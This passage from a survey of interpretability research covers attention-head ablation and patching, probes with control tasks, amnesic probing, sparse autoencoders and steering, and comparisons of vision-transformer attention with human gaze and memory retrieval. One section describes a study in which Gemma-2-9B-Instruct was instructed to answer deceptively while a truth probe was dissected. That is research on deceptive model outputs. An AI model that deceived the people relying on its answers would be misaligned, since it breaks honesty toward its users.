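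One of the most promising cases was a group of five heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses for calculating with clock times. Removing them reduced the probability of the correct answer to about 15 percent of its original value on clock-time problems, but to no less than 62 percent on other kinds of task. The most important of the five was in the first layer, and restoring its activation over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage.

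Quirke then moved this head's activation from a prompt about adding times to a matching one about subtracting them. This made the answer that addition would have given 3.4 times as likely, but that answer became 3.8 times as likely in a control where the operation stayed the same. The activation had carried over something broad about the prompt, such as its topic or format, but not addition.

None of the heads that Quirke fully tested transferred a computation cleanly. They covered about 8 of 15 model-task combinations, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method can detect some reusable instructions, since it recovered known ones when the target prompt left the task open. But overriding a task the prompt already specifies may be harder. In small transformers trained only on addition and subtraction, Quirke found a compact state that could override the specified task in one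 of three training runs. The result is therefore a reason for caution in interpreting individual heads, but it doesn't show that models lack reusable instructions.

The evidence for induction heads is stronger, because researchers identify them by what they do on random sequences. They play the same role in very different texts, although showing this isn't the same as moving an activation from one prompt to another.

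### Why a head attends where it does

All these tests start from where a head attends and measure the effects. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains why a head attends to one token instead of another, using pairs of features, one at the token that receives information and one at the token that supplies it. The paper adds these results to attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's features affect one another and the output. Earlier graphs held the attention weights fixed, so they could show information passing through a head but not why it came from a particular token.

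Such an explanation is possible because a score is a dot product. If each token's vector is a sum of features, the score is also a sum:

$$s=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,m_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the receiving token, $b_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the supplying token, and $m_{ij}$ measures how well the head's query and key matrices match the two features.

For an induction head at the second "cat" in a text, the largest term in the attention score might pair "this word is cat" with "the previous word was cat". If these features had strengths of 2 and 1.5 and a match of 2, they would multiply to add 6 to the score. Another pair with strengths of 1 each and a match of −1 would subtract 1, giving a total of 5. The separate terms show which properties of the two tokens made the head attend to the earlier one, which can't be read from the attention weight alone.

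*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) describes a related method for finding small sets of directions in which queries and keys align when the attention score is high. In large language models, the method found directions for categories of meaning and for binding features together.

Both methods explain attention scores, but a token can have a high score and contribute almost nothing. A complete account of a head would also need to trace what its value vectors add and whether later layers use it.

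## Probing: information a layer holds and information it uses

To find out what information a network has at a given layer, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the layer's activations. They freeze the network, run it on labeled text and record the activations at that layer. They then train the probe on the activations and labels, and test it on new text. If the probe can tell nouns from verbs, the layer contains information about part of speech.

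The simplest probe is linear and computes a weighted sum. Suppose a layer represents each word by two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and training gives the probe weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a bias of −1. The probe's score is then $s = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 - 1$, and the function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns this score into a probability.

| Word | Activations | Score | Probability of "noun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | (3, 1) | 1.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.6 | 0.83 |
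| sang | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 − 1 = −1.2 | 0.23 |

Probing helps test claims that a network selects information. If a layer had filtered out part of speech, the way Broadbent's filter blocks an unattended voice, a probe on that layer should do no better than guessing. A probe that does better is therefore evidence that the layer hasn't completely removed the property, but it is much weaker evidence that the network uses it.

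### When the probe learns the answers itself

A probe can memorize that "river" is a noun if the activations identify the word. It would then succeed even if the network represented nothing about parts of speech. To measure this memorization, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn the control task only by memorizing. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

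The figures below are for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model slightly older than BERT.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one at predicting parts of speech, but it was far better at memorizing. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because each word's identity is easier to read there.

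*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in a control task. The best strategy for a control task is therefore pure memorization, which makes it quite unlike the task it is supposed to match. As a result, it is hard to say how much selectivity is enough, though a value near zero is still a useful warning.

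Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would help the model solve the task. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting each state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They compared real and control probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random helpful state above a random unhelpful one (0.5 is chance). All 50 real probes had higher AUCs than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

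### Properties a network did not need

Even a well-controlled probe can find information that is irrelevant to the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgment. A probe could still tell past from present in one of these networks with 82.8 percent accuracy, where chance was 50 percent. The probe's accuracy was 82.9 percent when the network was trained on the same number of sentences with mixed tenses.

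Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent. Tense was harder to read, but whether the task required it still made almost no difference.

They then built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random places in half of the strings as noise. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. But when they reduced the network's internal vector from 600 numbers to as few as 10, the network did the task about as well as before, and the probe became worse at detecting the "c".

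This last result is some of the better evidence that limited capacity, here the width of a vector, can make a network select.

### Removing a property from BERT

A more direct way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove the property and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020).

Their method, iterative nullspace projection, starts from the direction a probe has learned, which is (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier example. The activations for "river" extend 2.6 units in this direction. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction leaves (1.44, −1.08), and the same procedure turns "sang" into (1.12, −0.84). The old probe now gives both words a score of −1, but their activations still differ, so a new probe might separate them again. The method trains that new probe, removes its direction too, and continues until probes do no better than always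 guessing the most common label.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The words were visible in the input, so BERT was normally right 94 percent of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
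|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the importance of a property. This is weak evidence by itself, since even a correlation of 0.75 would not be statistically significant with six properties. They also removed between 22 and 738 directions depending on the property, so the drops in performance are hard to compare.

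The results for phrase boundaries are more convincing. Probes found the boundaries easily, but removing them did not hurt BERT's predictions. BERT may still use them in earlier layers, since its predictions got somewhat worse when the researchers hid the word it had to predict and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers. Probes can apparently still detect a property after the network has stopped using it.

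The row for grammatical relations shows the main weakness of the method. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 directions at random did nearly as much damage as removing the ones linked to grammar. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments with more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of the words with that label. LEACE also removes few directions, and it provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the property.

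| Property | Original method | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In this repetition, the original method did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so it gave no evidence that BERT used those two. LEACE gave evidence that BERT used all three, but the effects were much smaller than in the original study. For grammatical relations, word prediction dropped by 87 points in the original study, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. BERT's final layer probably uses grammar to predict words, though much less than it first appeared. These methods could also understate the effect, because they leave behind any information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

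### Readable in one layer, used in another

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts objects in simple images and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what affected the answer. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For example, they copied the vector for one object from a run on an image with two objects into a run on an image with only that object. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could barely read the count from such vectors. In the last layers, probes read the count with more than 90 percent accuracy, but copying the vector had no effect.

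At the token from which the model produces its final answer, probes could read the count by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into this token in the middle layers, which would overwrite whatever they copied.

Vectors that a probe reads poorly probably affect the model's answer because they carry part of the evidence for the count. In images with three or four objects, copying a middle-layer vector often raised the answer without restoring the full count. This fits a model that combines partial signals from several places, none of which would be enough on its own for a probe to read the count accurately.

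Probe and intervention results can also agree in one model but not in another. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports informative probes in two models that handle both images and text. Changing activations along the probe's direction had the expected effect on spatial tasks in Chameleon-7B. It did not have that effect in the part of BAGEL that interprets images, and removing 16 directions at once there did not affect spatial tasks selectively. The researchers conclude that the information in BAGEL is entangled with more general abilities.

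### Taking a truth probe apart

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, make it possible to ask which parts of a probe's direction matter. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried this on a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had instructions to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. If $w$ is the probe's direction and $h$ the activation vector, the probe's score is roughly

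$$w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. The researchers removed different sets of 16 features, out of 16,384, and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Features aligned with the probe that also seem to affect the answer | 12.1% |
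| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

A feature's contribution to the probe's score is its alignment with the probe, $w\cdot d_i$, multiplied by its activation. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 adds nothing if it is inactive, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 10 adds 3. Tiwari and colleagues emphasize that the most aligned features had little effect, but once they took activation into account, 16 features had almost the same effect as the whole direction. Despite the paper's title, the information this probe reads overlaps considerably with the information the model uses.

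It is less clear that the model uses these features to represent truth. In a test of the 12.1 percent group, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The features may mostly make the model more likely to answer "True".

### Are sparse autoencoders better than probes?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that adding probes built on sparse autoencoder features to a set of standard probes did not improve average performance across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The paper simulated a researcher who used validation data to choose the best of five standard kinds of probe for each task. When the options also included sparse autoencoder probes, the researcher chose one for 14 tasks, but average performance on new data fell slightly. The features also did not help when data were scarce,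 unbalanced or mislabeled. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, and they should help in such difficult cases if this makes them closer to the network's own concepts than a probe's direction is.

One feature shows why such probes can fail. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. The feature responded mainly to the English words, although it had seemed to represent the concept of a living room.

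In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared how well methods detect a concept and how well they steer a model, which means changing its activations so that it writes about the concept. They tested 500 concepts at each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. Another language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and use of the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
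|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Difference in means is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. It detected concepts about as well as the linear probe but steered the model more than twice as well.

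The best direction for reading a concept from a layer's activations can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the activations, while something unrelated, such as the formality of the text, adds varying amounts of (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly because formality cancels out. But adding (1, −1) to the activations adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of formality. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite brain-imaging research that makes the same point.

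Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They relabeled features by checking which ones were active in online posts with particular tags, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though prompting still worked better. Some of the improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also did better with the new labels. But steering nearly caught up with prompting in how well it brought in the concept, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain.

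Sparse autoencoders need controls as much as probes do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts are frozen at random values. For several types of autoencoder, the best single feature in a partly random version detected concepts about as well as the best one in a fully trained version. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Editing a model's representations with the partly random versions also worked surprisingly well. A successful intervention therefore shows that the edited activations matter, but not that the autoencoder has found a feature the network learned.

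### What would show that a network selects a feature

Human selection doesn't simply delete ignored information. Unattended words can still prime responses, and negative priming would be impossible if an ignored stimulus left no trace. So the large amount of unused information that probes find in networks doesn't rule out that networks select as people do. But psychologists infer the trace from behavior, so they know it affected something, while a probe can find information that never affects the network's output.

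Probe accuracy is also a poor measure of attenuation, Treisman's proposed weakening of an ignored source. If a layer shrinks its activations along some direction to a hundredth of their size, a linear probe with weights a hundred times larger along that direction will give exactly the same answers, even if the signal has become too weak to influence later layers.

Good evidence of selection should therefore show that a feature is present, that the network amplifies it relative to other features, and that changing it changes the output. Suppose a model reads about a small red square and then has to name either its color or its size. Probes that are more accurate on these properties than on their control tasks should find both properties whichever question is asked. If the model selects by task, the activations for color should be larger relative to those for size when the question is about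 color. Replacing "red" with "blue" in those activations should then change the answer to the color question but not to the size question, and a random change of the same magnitude should change neither answer.

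## Attention in image models compared with human visual attention

Feature-based attention is the closest human counterpart to a network that amplifies one feature over others. Someone looking for a red book on a crowded shelf knows its color but not its location. During the search, nerve cells that respond best to red become more active, and those that respond best to very different colors become less active. Attention to a feature affects the cells that represent it anywhere in the visual field, whereas Posner's arrows directed attention to a place. Lindsay cites an experiment in which people who attended to one orientation were better at detecting faint striped patterns with that orientation than with any other. People can switch to a new feature from one trial to the next.

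### Attention as a change in gain

The feature similarity gain model, which the neuroscientists Treue and Martinez-Trujillo introduced, describes this kind of attention as multiplication. Attention scales each cell's response up or down, depending on how well the attended feature matches the cell's preferences. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, wrote the rule for the units of an artificial network as

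$$x'=(1+\beta f_c)\,x$$

where $x$ is the unit's response without attention, $\beta$ is the strength of attention, and $f_c$ is the unit's tuning to the attended category $c$. The tuning value is the unit's average response to images of that category minus its average response to all images, divided by the standard deviation. With $\beta$ at 0.5, attention to red would have these effects:

| Unit | Tuning to red | Response without attention | Response with attention |
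|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers red | 0.8 | 10 | 14 |
| Has no preference | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Prefers green | −0.6 | 10 | 7 |

A response of 0 stays at 0, so the rule can't produce a response to red where there was none. It can exaggerate a weak response, which may cause false alarms.

Lindsay and Miller applied the rule to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They replaced its last layer with separate yes-or-no classifiers for 20 categories, such as "bathtub" and "artichoke". They trained these classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on harder images, made by overlaying two photographs or arranging four in a grid. Chance accuracy was 50 percent.

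| Test images | Without attention | With attention at the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Two overlaid photographs | 64.4% | 83.2% |
| Four photographs in a grid | 55.6% | 78.4% |

These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the most effective strength of attention for each category and layer. The improvement still depended on the tuning values, since reversing their signs made performance worse. Attention helped more in later layers than in earlier ones, and applying it to all layers at once was no better than applying it to one. In a simpler task, detecting a striped pattern with a particular orientation, attention improved accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.

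The changes in activity were also realistic in size, at least for some data. From several experiments in which people looked for objects, Lindsay and Miller estimated that a helpful cue raises $\beta$ from about 0.37 to 0.51. At the average size of the tuning values, this changes a unit's activity by about 5 percent, compared with about 7 percent for nerve cells in a motion area of the monkey brain in a comparable situation. But to match monkeys' performance in another study, the network needed a 12 percent change, while the recorded cells increased their firing by only 3.6 percent. Gain in one brain area may therefore be only part of the explanation.

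### Why tuning and usefulness come apart

A unit that responds strongly to a category doesn't necessarily help the network recognize it. A unit's tuning describes which images activate it, but its effect on the answer depends on how later layers use its output. For example, a unit that detects pale, rounded rims may respond most strongly to bathtubs. If its output increases the network's score for a bowl of soup instead, amplifying the unit will make the network worse at finding bathtubs.

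Lindsay and Miller used gradients to measure how each unit's activity would have to change to favor the right answer. The correlation between these gradients and the units' category tuning rose from about 0.2 in the early layers to about 0.5 in the late ones. Even in the last four layers, some units strongly tuned to a category had negative gradients for it.

This mismatch explains why attention based on tuning worked best late in the network. Amplifying the units that prefer a category in one layer doesn't reliably amplify those that prefer it in the next, and can even weaken them. Scaling units by their gradients instead made attention in the middle layers significantly more effective. At the last layers, the two methods performed equally well.

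The brain might also target the cells that are most useful for a task rather than those that prefer the attended feature. Lindsay and Miller propose testing this by having an animal attend to the same orientation in two tasks, once to report whether it is present and once to report the color of the pattern that has it. Attention should change the cells' responses in the same way in both tasks if it depends on which orientation they prefer, and in different ways if it depends on how useful they are for each task.

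### Where the goal comes from

The researchers chose the category and calculated how to scale each VGG-16 unit themselves, so the experiment shows that gain can improve performance but not how a network would learn to apply it. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also objects to the yes-or-no classifiers, because a brain keeps its general abilities when it takes on a new goal. The paper instead keeps the network's original 1,000 categories and reconfigures the network for each goal.

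Networks can learn to control their own gain. *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention* (2025) combines a fixed network that can classify only single digits with a second network that learns to open and close gates in the first. The gates allowed the classifier to handle images containing several digits by selecting the relevant one based on its location or features. The classifier needs this selection because it can't handle several digits by itself, which is unusually close to Broadbent's reason for selection.

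Gain also helps explain selective listening. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures* compares people with models that learn how much to amplify each feature of a sound. The full model matched human performance better than every alternative, including versions with gains in only the early or late layers. The late-only version was by far the worst match, whereas attention in VGG-16 helped most when applied to late layers. These results aren't directly comparable, because the listening study measured similarity to people and the VGG-16 study measured accuracy.

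### The case that self-attention is grouping

Vision transformers have self-attention but no comparable signal for the task. They cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Every patch can receive information from every other, and an extra "class token" usually gathers the information for classification.

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that self-attention groups similar patches instead of selecting among them. They interpret the dot product of a query and a key as a measure of similarity. If a red patch's attention weights are mostly on other red patches, its output is mostly an average of their values, and its vector becomes more like theirs. Gestalt psychologists described a similar tendency in people, who see red dots scattered among blue ones as belonging together.

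Mehrani and Tsotsos add that information passes through a vision transformer in only one direction, so goals and expectations can't influence earlier layers. Self-attention could then correspond only to bottom-up attention.

To test for grouping, they created 1,800 images with rows of shapes from two groups, which differed in one property such as hue or size. They measured the output of each attention module separately for every channel, meaning every entry of the output vectors. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the average values for the two groups, the grouping index is

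$$\frac{|A_1-A_2|}{A_1+A_2}$$

For example, averages of 0.6 and 0.4 give an index of 0.2. In a standard vision transformer, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer, and for hue it was above 0.6 in the first layer. The index was also clearly above 0 in nearly all layers of the other models.

This is weak evidence that self-attention does the grouping. The index ignores the sign of the difference, so random variation also makes it positive. If every patch attended only to itself, the index could still be high, because red and blue patches already have different vectors. Comparing the index before and after each attention module would be a better test.

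A second experiment used images with one odd item, such as a red shape in a grid of green ones. People notice such items almost immediately, an effect called pop-out. Mehrani and Tsotsos averaged the output of each attention module over all channels into a map of the image. They simulated a viewer who looked at the highest point of the map, ruled it out and moved to the next. In the standard vision transformer, most layers found the odd item less often than chance, even with 100 looks. The models did somewhat better when the item differed in color. In photographs, the values in nearly all the maps were higher for the ordinary objects than for the odd one.

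The maps may not show what the model attended to. The output at a patch contains what that patch received from other patches, not how much weight they gave it. If every patch attended to the odd item, information about that item would spread across the image, and the map might not peak there. Mehrani and Tsotsos chose the output because it is what affects later layers. This is reasonable for studying how the model represents the image, but it makes the results less informative about selection.

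### Patches that attend to different things

The argument from the formula also doesn't account for queries and keys coming from different learned matrices, so a query and a key can match and produce a high score even when their patches look different. Suppose (1, 0) represents a red patch and (0, 1) a blue one. If both matrices leave the vectors unchanged, the red patch's query has a dot product of 1 with a red key and 0 with a blue one. If the key matrix instead swaps the two entries, the scores reverse, and red patches attend more to blue patches than to red ones.

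*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) measured attention weights directly in 16 models, using the same photographs of odd objects. In most models, patches gave most of their weight to the same kind of object in early layers, and more to other objects and the background in later layers.

The learned matrices followed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues decomposed the combined query and key matrices into pairs of directions, one for the patch that receives information and one for the patch that supplies it. The two directions were similar in early layers but less so in later ones. In the middle layers of some models, their average cosine similarity fell to 0, so patches no longer favored others like themselves. In several models, including some trained without labels, the similarity rose again near the end. Grouping therefore describes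 many early layers well, but not self-attention in general. Attending to the background can help a model interpret an object in context, but that isn't necessarily selection in the psychological sense either.

### Comparing attention heads with human gaze

Training matters as well as architecture. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, trained 36 vision transformers on the same photographs. Half learned to predict labels. The other half used DINO, which trains a network without labels to give matching outputs for different crops of a picture. The researchers then showed the models video clips frame by frame. They treated the patch that a head's class token weighted most as the head's "gaze" and compared it with eye-tracking data.

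The best heads in the 12-layer DINO models were so close to typical adult gaze that the difference was not statistically significant. Models trained on labels were much further away. The comparison used only the five best of each model's 72 heads, so it doesn't show that the DINO models as a whole attended like people.

In the layers that came closest to human gaze, the 144 DINO heads formed three groups: 24 mostly attended to faces, 92 to whole figures and 28 to the background. The heads that favored faces spent a median of 92 percent of their viewing time on them, compared with 65 percent for adults. When two boys talked in one clip, adults switched between their faces four times, while these heads mostly stayed on one boy. The models processed each frame separately, so they had no access to movements of the mouth or head. The match with human gaze was also worse for cartoons and nature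 films.

Yamamoto and colleagues also found that the heads that favored faces showed pop-out, attending to shapes that differed from the others in color, size or orientation. This contradicts any general claim that self-attention can't produce pop-out. But they demonstrated it with five artificial images, whereas Mehrani and Tsotsos used thousands. The two studies also measured different things in differently trained models, so the disagreement may be smaller than it seems.

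An attention head can attend to the same places as people without contributing to the answer. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared 17 models with people completing sequences of symbols, such as ABCDDCB followed by A. The attention of one group of heads correlated with human gaze in every model. But heads that contributed to the answer could attend to the same symbol as heads that didn't.

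Researchers can also train a model to match human gaze. In *Gaze-VLM* (2025), 42 percent of the ten most-attended patches fell within the area where people looked, and training on gaze data raised this to 68 percent. The training made the attention maps more humanlike, but this is weak evidence on whether self-attention resembles human attention without such training.

### Models with a top-down signal

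Some models let a goal influence attention. Image-captioning models, for example, weight parts of the picture using the text they have written so far. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, compare this with gain in the visual system. They trained four such models and recorded the eye movements of 49 people. The task was either to describe a photograph or to say what a person in it was paying attention to.

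| | Models that write with an LSTM | Models that write with a transformer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with human gaze, as a share of the match between two people | 81–89% | 47–74% | 100% |
| Effective number of patches attended, out of 196 | about 195 | 91–148 | 18–26 |
| Correlation between attention maps for the two tasks | 0.75–0.77 | 0.34–0.35 | 0.66 |

The LSTM models matched human gaze best, although they spread their attention almost evenly over the picture. This was possible because the researchers compared rankings, so a patch with a weight of 0.0052 ranks above one with 0.0051, just as it would if the weights were 0.5 and 0.01. Christian and colleagues note that diffuse maps may also have an advantage because people explore a picture before deciding what to say. The transformer models' attention was sharper and changed more between tasks than the LSTMs' did, but it changed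 much more than people's did. None of the models resembled people on all three measures.

The best evidence that self-attention can resemble primate attention comes from Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025), in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*. Their model has a memory that influences its attention weights. It performed a task like Posner's, in which a cue indicated which of four striped patterns was likely to rotate. When the cue was fully reliable during training, the model detected about 50 percent of 10-degree rotations at the cued location and about 15 percent at an uncued one. An uninformative cue made little difference.

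The attention weights concentrated on the cued location, stayed there while the screen was blank, evened out when the patterns appeared, and shifted back to the cued location shortly before a rotation was due. Changing the weights at the time of the rotation changed the model's performance, but changing them during the cue had little effect. Experiments that stimulate a monkey's superior colliculus, a brain area involved in attention, have found the same dependence on timing. The model is very simple, with only four patches per image, but it shows that self-attention can produce humanlike cueing effects when memory provides a goal.

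*Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* presents a model that reproduces a limit of human attention called inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something obvious while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, which Zhao and colleagues describe, half of the people counting basketball passes in a video missed a person in a gorilla suit.

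### Which mechanism better deserves the name?

The term "attention" describes added gain control better than it describes self-attention in an ordinary image classifier. In human experiments, changing a person's goal can change how their visual system responds to the same picture. Gain control reproduces this effect directly. A trained vision transformer without a task signal always computes the same attention weights for the same picture, so it can't look first for red and then for green.

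However, gain control is no closer to human attention in its reason for selection. Like a gate on an attention head, gain in VGG-16 saves no processing. It helps because objects in a crowded image interfere with one another in the later layers. Interference may be one reason people need attention too, but it isn't the same as lacking the resources to process everything.

The best argument for calling self-attention "attention" is that it computes its own weights for each input, while Lindsay and Miller had to set the gains by hand. An attention weight also multiplies a value vector, which is a form of gain. Grouping may be part of human attention too, since *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans* uses the similarity between patches to model how attention spreads through an object. If the queries also depend on a goal, as they do in the model by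 Morgan and colleagues, the name suits self-attention nearly as well as it suits gain control. In a vision-language model, the user's question can provide that goal, and Stroop and flanker tests examine how well the model keeps to it when other information conflicts.

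## Transformer attention as a model of human reading and memory

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have compared self-attention to retrieving something from memory instead of selecting something to look at or listen to. A reader who reaches the verb in "the key to the cabinets is on the table" has to connect it with "key", several words earlier. A transformer can make the same connection by giving attention weight to the earlier token.

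### Retrieving a subject by its cues

According to the theory of cue-based retrieval, people can hold only one to three items in the focus of attention and have to retrieve anything else from working memory. The current word supplies the cues. For example, "is" takes a singular subject, so its cues are "subject" and "singular". The reader compares these cues with all the items in memory at once and retrieves the best match, such as the singular subject "key". If several items match, retrieval can be slower or less accurate, an effect psychologists call similarity-based interference.

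*If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from an experiment by Julie Van Dyke. People read "was complaining" more slowly after "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous" than after "the resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse". Both versions mention a warehouse, but it is the subject of a verb only in the first, so there it matches one of the cues readers use to work out who was complaining.

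A similar item can also speed readers up if the sentence is ungrammatical. "The key to the cabinets are" and "the key to the cabinet are" contain the same error, but people read "are" faster in the first, an effect called agreement attraction. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023), Timkey and Linzen explain that readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" by mistake, miss the error and skip the slow process of repairing the sentence. In *Agreement Attraction in Comprehension* (2009), Wagers, Lau and Phillips argued from seven experiments that the mistake happens when the verb prompts readers to retrieve the subject, not because they had stored "key" as a plural.

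### From cues to queries

*Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (Ryu and Lewis, 2021) points out how closely this resembles self-attention. The query at the verb corresponds to the cues, the keys of earlier tokens to the features of the items in memory, an attention score to how active an item becomes, and the values to the content that the reader retrieves.

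Suppose that a head's score for each noun is the number of cues it matches, and that only the two nouns compete. Softmax then gives these attention weights:

| Sentence | Cues matched by "key" | Cues matched by "cabinet(s)" | Weight on "key" | Weight on "cabinet(s)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets is | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The key to the cabinet is | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The key to the cabinet are | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
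| The key to the cabinets are | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the wrong noun competes equally with the right one, as the theory of agreement attraction requires. A real transformer learns its queries and keys while it learns to predict text, so they don't consist of labeled features like "plural". Timkey and Linzen see this as an advantage, since researchers who model cue-based retrieval usually have to choose the features by hand.

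In the theory, however, a reader retrieves one item, which may be the wrong one, whereas an attention head produces a weighted average, here half "key" and half "cabinets". Retrieving the wrong noun half the time is different from retrieving a blend every time, even if the average reading times are equal.

### Eye movements and the trouble with correlations

The simplest way to compare self-attention with reading is to check whether people spend more time looking at the words that receive more attention weight. Bensemann, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this for 31 versions of 11 types of transformer in *Eye Gaze and Self-attention*. They averaged the attention each word received from all tokens in its sentence, over all the heads in a layer, and compared it with dwell time, the total time people's eyes rested on the word.

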